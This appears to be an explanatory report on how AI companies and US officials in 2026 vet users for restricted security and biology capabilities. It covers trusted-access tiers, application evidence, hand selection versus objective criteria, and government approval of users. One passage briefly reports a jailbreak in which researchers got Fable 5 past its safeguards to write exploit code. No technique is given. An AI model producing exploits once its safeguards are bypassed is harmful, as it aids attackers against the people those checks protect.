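# Human gatekeepers who control access to powerful AI, and the discretion they exercise

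## Who stands between a user and a powerful AI system?

In 2026 almost anyone can open an account and use the standard versions of AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. But a few systems, and some capabilities of the standard ones, are available only after a person approves the user. So far the restricted capabilities are mostly in computer security and biology. The person who decides whether to give a user access is a gatekeeper, and may work for the developer, a government or the user's own employer.

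A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems and report the weak points, may ask a model for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in the same words a criminal would use. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows GPT-5.5 responding to such a request differently depending on the user's account. The prompt asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. For an ordinary account, the model gave a security warning, or refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted account, it produced a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit and instructions for running it. When a follow-up prompt told the model to try the exploit on a live address, it refused the vetted account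 too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, complied and broke into the test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it intends the system to work but aren't evidence of how reliably it works.

A dual-use request is one that a legitimate professional and an attacker could word identically, so reading it more closely doesn't help to tell them apart. OpenAI ties wider access to confidence about who is using the model, what systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A criminal can make the same claims in a prompt as an honest user, so somebody has to check the user as well as the prompt.

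Software still sorts most requests. A classifier is a program that labels a request as allowed or suspect and can block it. In mid-2026 Anthropic described two kinds of security request that its classifiers blocked on some of its models. The first was writing ransomware, which is almost always malicious, and users could not get access through the company's ordinary application form. The second was exploiting vulnerabilities, which has legitimate defensive uses, so users could apply for access. Once a reviewer approves a user, the classifiers loosen for that user only.

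Developers organise these approvals into trusted-access programmes, which give verified users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get. An access tier is a level of a programme with its own entry conditions and permitted uses. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers, with permitted uses ranging from malware analysis and incident response up to authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids.

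A programme's rules rarely settle every case, so decision-makers have discretion to choose among the outcomes the rules permit. According to an October 2026 description, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* would take "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. One reviewer could follow that rule by refusing a police contractor, and another by asking it for more documents.

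Most research on this kind of discretion concerns frontline officials, public employees such as welfare caseworkers who deal with people directly and decide their cases. (Researchers call them "street-level bureaucrats", a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky.) Reviewers at AI companies are not public employees, and how far the findings apply to them remains an open question, but their working conditions look similar. Both groups decide about strangers on incomplete information, and both can have more applicants than they have time to review. In December 2026, Anthropic was warning that reviews for its middle tier were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

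### Four kinds of gatekeeper

The easiest gatekeeper to picture is the company reviewer. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, blocked his request with an error message that linked to an application form. He filled it in and was approved for dual-use security work a few days later. This is one applicant's account of a fairly smooth process, and people who gave up at the form or whom a reviewer turned down have less reason to write about it.

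Government officials can also decide who gets access, by approving or removing names on a company's list of users. Anthropic reviews every applicant for its top tier "in collaboration with the US government". Officials can also block whole groups of users at once. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, and the company then suspended access for every customer.

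When an AI company approves an organisation, an administrator there usually decides who may use the new capabilities. In Daybreak, the security suite OpenAI was offering by late 2026, the looser safeguards are off by default even after approval, and a workspace owner turns them on for chosen staff. Anthropic caps its middle tier at 75 users per organisation and its top tier at 25, so an administrator at a large firm may have to choose among colleagues who all have a plausible claim to access.

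The last kind of gatekeeper is a professional who puts requests to the model on a client's behalf. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude to examine a customer's systems and give the customer only the finished work. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A small business without security staff might get the benefit of a restricted model only this way. This stretches the ordinary sense of "gatekeeper", since the client never applies for access and is never refused it. But the client still depends on the professional to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers to pass on, and has little means of knowing what the model could have done.

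One request can depend on several of these people. Before a tester at a security firm can probe a power company's network, a reviewer must admit the firm (perhaps with a government official's agreement), an administrator must give the tester access, and the tester must think the test is worth running. Any of them can stop the request, and the person who made it may not be able to tell who did. Anthropic explains to customers why someone with approval might still be blocked, and its first advice is to ask their own administrator.

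### From staged release to vetted users

OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI therefore published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, a practice the company called staged release. During those nine months the team monitored public forums and found minimal evidence of misuse, though they conceded that state-backed groups would be hard to detect this way. The debate was mostly about when to publish the model, with little attention to who should get it. Still, OpenAI's staff were already acting as gatekeepers when they chose four universities and institutes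 to receive research access to the larger models under negotiated agreements.

Withholding a model's files does not reliably stop others from rebuilding or obtaining it. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at two universities independently rebuilt GPT-2, and that one group published its version. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

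OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own servers and having customers send requests through an interface. It allowed only approved customers and uses, and before a customer's product could go live, staff asked how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, which accepted very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI removed the general waitlist in November 2021, crediting its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

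Shevlane (2022) set out the theory in *Structured Access*. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer then sets use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. Some of these controls are built into the software, and others are procedures such as vetting users. Controls on modification and copying stop users from getting around the use controls. A major practical advantage is that the developer can revoke access later, whereas it can't recall a file it has released. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because whoever received the model could alter it and pass it on.

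He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers who have something to sell and may answer to nobody. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that open release would spread power less widely than people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. The second point seems right, but the first depends on institutions that somebody would have to build. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already proposed one in 2021, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing their access after reporting something unflattering. Five years later, RUSI was still describing access standards as fragmented, with each lab setting them ad hoc.

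In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as part of Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in early June, the company added about 150 more, chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities, far more than the roughly 200 organisations it had selected. A week later it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, alongside a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.

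Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model in June, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that their November successors are too. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on security and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI withheld particular files from nearly everyone for a few months, whereas in 2026 the same system serves both the public and a few vetted users, and what it will do for a user depends on what a gatekeeper has concluded about them.

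### Why developers restrict access

Misuse is the reason developers stress most for restricting access. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That skill is as valuable to a thief as it is to a defender checking whether a patch works.

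Computing power is also scarce. OpenAI gave the cost of running large models as one of its reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers were to pay by use until capacity allowed otherwise. Price limited access in this case, without any reviewer judging users, so it is best treated separately from decisions people make about individual users.

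The commercial motive is harder to establish, because companies have less reason to advertise it. In 2020, though, OpenAI listed revenue first among its three reasons for choosing an interface over open release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and argued that selective access lets the labs limit hacking tools to trusted users while making money from them. OpenAI, however, states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to its security tiers.

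The mixture of motives matters because each calls for different evidence about an applicant. A reviewer who wants to keep criminals out should look at identity and authorisation. But one factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. That may be a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous, and it probably favours large, well-known organisations over honest freelancers.

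### What needs no approval

Most people will never deal with any of these gatekeepers. Even security staff can use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and triage alerts, and Anthropic tells them not to apply for access for such work. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that over 95% of sessions ran without triggering its classifiers. When the classifiers were triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which is much better than a refusal.

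But an average over all sessions doesn't show how unevenly the restrictions affect users. Anthropic was then diverting most requests about biology and chemistry, so a molecular biologist could have run into the restrictions every day while a novelist never noticed them.

Open-weight models also have no gatekeeper, since people download and run them themselves. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer monitor use of those copies or revoke access to them. RUSI notes that some open models are approaching the best closed ones in tests of security skill, although the closed ones keep an edge in the most advanced exploitation work. As that gap narrows, refusing someone access to a closed model harms an honest applicant less and protects less against a dishonest one.

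For users who do need approval, the first question is whether decisions are fair, or whether applicants with equal claims are treated differently because of their name, nationality or connections. The second is whether decisions are consistent, so that the same application would get the same answer from another reviewer, or from the same reviewer on another day. The third is whether anyone is held accountable when a reviewer refuses a hospital's defenders or approves a thief. Developers have published little about whom they refuse and how those cases turn out, so much of the evidence comes from welfare offices, asylum courts, hiring and peer review, where researchers have been able to observe gatekeepers at work.

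## How do AI companies decide who gets access?

A company that restricts a model can choose the users itself, or it can publish conditions and let people apply. Anthropic moved from the first method towards the second during 2026. In April it picked the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview. By October anyone with a paid Claude plan and a government photo ID who could describe some security work they do could apply for a later Mythos model, although an individual's approval covers only defensive work. OpenAI and Google also use both methods, in different proportions.

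### An application to the Cyber Verification Program

Companies have to tell applicants what they require, so published conditions are easier to examine than private choices. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when three tiers replaced it. All three include the Mythos models.

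| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
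| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a six-person penetration-testing firm wants Claude to write exploits. Fixed rules decide the first steps. The firm needs Red Team Access, since the Defense tier doesn't cover exploit development, and it must apply from an Enterprise or API account, because Anthropic limits its cheaper plans to Defense. Only an owner or administrator of the account may submit the application. A freelancer doing the same work couldn't get Red Team Access, however skilled, because individuals can't go beyond the lowest tier.

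The next step is to verify identity. The applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and their firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. Software could do most of this checking, but Anthropic's instructions don't specify whether software or a person compares the documents.

The firm then gives its word that it has certain protections in place, including phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software later enforces some of the technical conditions by keeping a workspace (the part of a company's account where the approved team works) inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. But those settings can't show whether the firm ran the background checks.

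What the firm must prove about its work depends on how established it is. A firm with a public standing in the trade needs just one of four things in its own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST

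A smaller firm with none of these needs everything on a longer list. It must have had a business registration for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. (A later section considers whom such rules favour.)

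A company's own red team, the staff who test its systems by attacking them, must instead show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current audit certificate or a scheme that has paid for bug reports for a year. It must also name its leader, give its approximate headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. As evidence of skill, it provides certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

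Some of this evidence takes hardly any judgement to assess. CREST either lists a firm or doesn't, and Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, warning that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A redacted test report takes more judgement, because a reviewer has to decide whether the work is real and whether enough of it is still visible to show anything. Anthropic also tells applicants that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval, so somebody probably has to exercise judgement beyond the checklist, although the company doesn't say who makes the decision. The backlog for this tier also suggests human judgement, because a program that compared certificates with a register would not need two weeks.

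Most of the evidence shows that an applicant is skilled and traceable, and only indirectly suggests that they are honest. A criminal can also find a flaw, report it and get credit for it. Still, a registered business with named staff and past clients has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous account, and Anthropic would know whom to report.

People clearly decide who gets access at the top tier, where Anthropic works with the US government (whose role is covered in its own section below). Applicants must show they have authority to test systems of this kind and list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators towards the Defense tier.

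A firm that already qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while it waits. It receives an email with a decision or a request for more information. A refused applicant keeps access to the public models and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or the evidence is stronger. The instructions don't describe an appeal process.

Even with tier approval, the six-person firm could use the model only on its own systems and for independent research into flaws. Client work, which is the firm's business, needs a second approval for each service, with a target review time of about a week. In that application, the firm describes who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

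After that, both people and software control access. The firm's administrator assigns it to users. Anthropic's software counts them, and if the firm exceeds its limit, every workspace loses the programme's access until the number comes down. Classifiers still block some requests, including a few that the tier permits. By default, the programme also requires people to review the safety flags that software raises, so Anthropic generally keeps members' data. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion". This power depends on a breach, but Anthropic also judges whether one has occurred.

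### Choosing members by hand

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead picked members based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of the organisations that joined in June 2026, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and added industries that were poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each still had to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

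A checklist probably could not make this kind of choice. Someone has to know which hospitals and banks depend on which software in order to estimate how many people an attack would reach. Someone also has to look at the whole group to notice that water companies are missing, whereas a reviewer in the Cyber Verification Program can consider applicants one at a time.

Hand selection makes most sense when one wrong approval could do grave harm and no later check would catch it. Anthropic was roughly in that position in June, when it wrote that releasing Mythos-level security skills to everyone would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. If software can't reliably stop malicious users, much of the protection has to come from not admitting them. A small membership lets staff look closely at each organisation, and not publishing a list of acceptable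 documents gives criminals less guidance on what to forge. The benefits can also extend far beyond the members, because a fix in widely used code protects people with no connection to the project. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

But an organisation can lose out because nobody thought of it. If Anthropic overlooked the maintainer of an obscure but essential piece of software, the maintainer had no refusal to challenge and no chance to supply a missing document. The figure of 100 million people is also Anthropic's own estimate, and an outsider can't easily tell how close an unsuccessful candidate came.

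Better safeguards weaken the case for choosing by hand who gets access, and Anthropic has relaxed its selection process as its classifiers have improved. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos would join the Cyber Verification Program, and said that work on classifiers and other safeguards had let it widen access. Glasswing continued, with a narrower focus on those who protect critically important infrastructure.

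### OpenAI's argument against manual decisions

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, describing it as an "identity and trust-based framework" (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could get looser safeguards by proving who they were. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a self-service process in which users submit a photo of a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company.

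In April OpenAI adopted this practice as a principle. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and said the company would automate them over time. OpenAI wanted to expand access based on evidence about users rather than manual decisions, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this approach with the short list of Glasswing partners that Anthropic had announced a week earlier. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

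One argument is about the number of applicants. OpenAI was planning for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need access. No review team could study that many applicants the way Anthropic studied its Glasswing partners.

The other argument for clear conditions is that they make decisions less arbitrary, which would matter even at a company with unlimited staff. If the condition is a valid ID and a verified employer, applicants can find out beforehand whether they qualify, and anyone wrongly refused can point to the mistake. Two applicants with the same documents should get the same answer, whether or not either of them knows someone at OpenAI. Applicants don't have these protections when a reviewer relies on a general impression of trustworthiness, even if that impression is right.

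But an identity check can't establish what somebody intends to do. A thief with a clean record and a real passport would pass. OpenAI therefore relies on software that monitors for suspicious activity after granting access, and on safeguards that still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Its approach works only as well as that monitoring does, whereas Glasswing relied more on choosing whom to admit.

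Objective criteria can also be bad. A rule that requires a government ID treats everyone alike, but it shuts out a careful researcher who publishes under a pseudonym and wants to keep doing so. Someone at the company still chose the rule. Applicants benefit from being able to see and criticise that choice, but the benefit is smaller than the word "objective" suggests.

OpenAI also still decides manually who can use its most permissive models. In February these were open by invitation only. In April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and Willison noted that users had to fill in a separate application form to get the best tools. According to Axios, the company expected reviewing and verifying applicants to take time. The May version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went first to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly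 to refuse less and didn't expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test, so approved users mostly got fewer refusals and little extra capability.

OpenAI's May terms required individuals using its most permissive models to switch on extra account protection from 1 June, though organisations could instead attest that their staff logins resisted phishing. The company expected to widen access as it got better at verifying organisations, limiting each user to approved purposes and detecting misuse, which is consistent with its promise to automate "over time". In 2026, then, the argument against manual decisions fitted OpenAI's practice fairly well in the lower tier but hardly at all in the upper tier. In practice OpenAI and Anthropic were closer than their public statements suggest, since both checked identity for basic defensive work and more closely examined anyone who wanted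 to practise attacks.

### Biology stays closer to invitation

Both companies are more selective in biology. In *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that it had set up a programme with the US government to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, and that it expected to open enrolment soon. That month, the technology vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only. Approval for security work doesn't carry over to biology, so a member of the Cyber Verification Program who asks Claude about a virus meets the same biology safeguards as before.

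OpenAI limits its biology programme to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it, although it objects to picking winners in security. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers signs of good governance and safety, including an institution's biosafety controls. It calls this approach conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

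This difference would make sense if the right method depends on how bad a mistake could be. A pathogen that has started to spread can't be patched the way software can after an attack. Biologists also tend to work in institutions with safety committees, which a company can inspect, while a freelance bug hunter has no equivalent to show. Biologists outside such institutions are at a disadvantage, and neither company describes an individual route for them like the one in security.

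### Google's head start for chosen defenders

At first, Google gave less public explanation than either rival. In July 2026 it restricted a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program and named its priorities. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, by Google's vice-president for security and privacy (Flynn, 2026), lists them as governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms that much other software depends on. Flynn said the program had more than 650 participating partners.

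An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, the staff who manage it as a customer. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs anyone who isn't yet a Cloud customer to instructions for getting started. Applicants therefore need a commercial relationship with Google before it makes a security decision about them, though the account team doesn't necessarily make that decision. Google then runs a background check on the organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations", a phrase the company doesn't define. A reviewer might hold a badly handled data breach against an applicant, or a contract with a foreign police force, or neither.

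Partners may give the specialised security model only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must track who uses it, and may not share or resell access. Permitted tasks include authorised simulated attacks and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and its release is an example of how the programme works for a new general model. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Google gave it first to "a subset of cyber defenders" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and planned to widen access step by step through Fairwind. Outsiders can tell little from that phrase about why Google included one security team and made another wait. Developers, companies and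 consumers were to follow "as soon as possible", but Google gave no date.

They followed on 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release. The head start lasted 13 days. A rough choice by category is easier to defend for such a short restriction than for a permanent one, because a deserving organisation that Google missed didn't wait long, and a long review of each applicant might have outlasted the restriction. The argument doesn't extend to Google's specialised security models, which remain exclusive to some Fairwind partners.

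### Differential access

All these programmes are based on differential access, an idea researchers proposed in 2025. Under this approach, developers consider who could use a capability for defence as well as whether it is dangerous, and shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. A developer who thinks only about misuse would withhold any dangerous capability from everyone, but determined attackers have other ways to get it, while honest defenders go without.

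The proposal restricts access more as the model gets more dangerous, in three levels. The developer promotes access to modest capabilities by releasing the model openly or helping defenders adopt it. It manages access to riskier capabilities by checking users and controlling what each may do. It denies access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, allowing only a few selected users, but still looks for ways to pass some of the benefit on to other defenders.

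The developer decides which defenders to admit by weighing their criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much harm would follow if someone broke into the organisation, and maturity is the organisation's ability to use a powerful tool safely and protect it from theft. A large software supplier probably scores high on both, while a small shop scores low and would get no direct access under a managed scheme for a high-risk system.

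A hospital with one overworked IT manager is a hard case. It provides a critical service, but giving it a model that writes exploits would probably do little for its security and might create a new vulnerability. A rule based only on security maturity would help organisations that already have good defences. The proposal would instead reach such hospitals indirectly, through trusted service providers or tools with reduced capabilities.

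Anthropic took this path in August. It argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert. So it let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested fixes but doesn't let users ask the model for an exploit. It also began working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Where this works, Anthropic vets the company that makes the product, and the product's design limits what everyone else can do, so nobody has to judge whether each hospital is trustworthy.

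Differential access gives the best available reason for favouring some honest applicants over others, but it doesn't include a method for ranking them. It is meant as a flexible framework that leaves the weighing to the developer. Two reviewers could both accept it and still disagree about whether a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used encryption library should get access before a regional water company.

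### How many applicants get in?

The companies' rules and announcements contain no approval or refusal rates. They include member counts for Glasswing and Fairwind, among others. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals was the number it planned to admit. None of these figures comes with the number of applicants, so Google's 650 could be nearly everyone who applied or a small fraction.

Even if a company published its approval rate, that figure alone could mislead. People who see that they lack the certificates may never apply, which would make the programme look more generous than it is. Someone who fails, reapplies a week later and succeeds could count as one approval or as a refusal and an approval. An applicant to Anthropic who asks for Red Team Access and receives Defense Access has been partly refused, but the company could record that as an approval. Companies could produce more useful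 figures by tracking each applicant from the first form to the final answer, then reporting the results by tier and type of applicant, with how long each one waited and whether a person or a program decided.

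## What happened when the US government began approving users?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose who could use their restricted models. That month, US officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline, then approved a list of organisations to use one of them. OpenAI launched its next model only to customers the government had approved. By August, the White House had a framework for later models but kept the framework private.

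### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on new models concerns those with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. The developer and officials would also choose "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, partly to help secure critical infrastructure.

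A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the Washington lobbying firm BGR. One section of the signed order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order sets no test for becoming a trusted partner. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an organisation that officials turned down would have no claim under it.

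### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a Commerce Department directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had roughly 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check users' nationality in real time, as the law firm Spencer Fane explains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

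The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if such a narrow flaw were always grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release anything new.

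Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe and Google asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Some of them had a stake in the outcome because they were losing a tool they used. Officials may also have had evidence they couldn't share, but outsiders had no way to check whether they did.

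On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the decision. His second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, so access now depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality.

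Fatimah (2026) noted the next day, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, that it was unclear which companies had made the list. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, so many of them probably had to keep waiting. Because the list was for US organisations, it left out foreign bodies with similar defensive duties, such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Semafor reported frustration among European officials and other allies at depending on decisions made in Washington.

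The public still couldn't use Fable 5, even though it was the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about who the users were. They had a list of the institutions that would get Mythos 5, whereas anyone who learned the jailbreak could have tried it on Fable 5 if it had been public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments but, as Spencer Fane points out, he set no criteria for doing so.

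### OpenAI's first 20 customers

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

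OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave roughly 20 customers access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models. OpenAI didn't name the customers, according to the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The restriction also applied to Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI considered competitive with GPT-5.5, which it was already selling.

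Officials' role in choosing the customers is less clear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and passed on the names. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that officials approved access customer by customer. O'Brien also says the administration approved the customers, so officials probably did more than receive a list. But without the names OpenAI first proposed, outsiders can't tell whether officials removed any.

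GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and a day after Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Faster Cyber Clock as Gold Eagle Goes Live* (2026). Officially it pools reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates the fixes, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, explains. An anonymous source told CNBC that it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. (CNBC's report is available as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).)

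That second role doesn't follow from the June order, which directed officials to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and covered trusted partners in a different section. Officials could have combined the two jobs later, but CNBC attributes the claim about Gold Eagle to only one person.

On 4 August officials went through the new framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Some of the contents came out through people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites:

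- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Open models are exempt.
- Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

It is unclear from the sources who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

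In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the chance to see it, although Forlini reported that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that trusted-partner status was highly sought after and that people outside the administration were confused about it. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

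A firm that wanted to become a trusted partner had no published list of requirements to meet, which put it in a harder position than an applicant refused by Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A security firm that lacks a certificate for that program can find out which one it needs and apply again.

Later that month, the White House also wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so even an allied government's testers risked losing early access.

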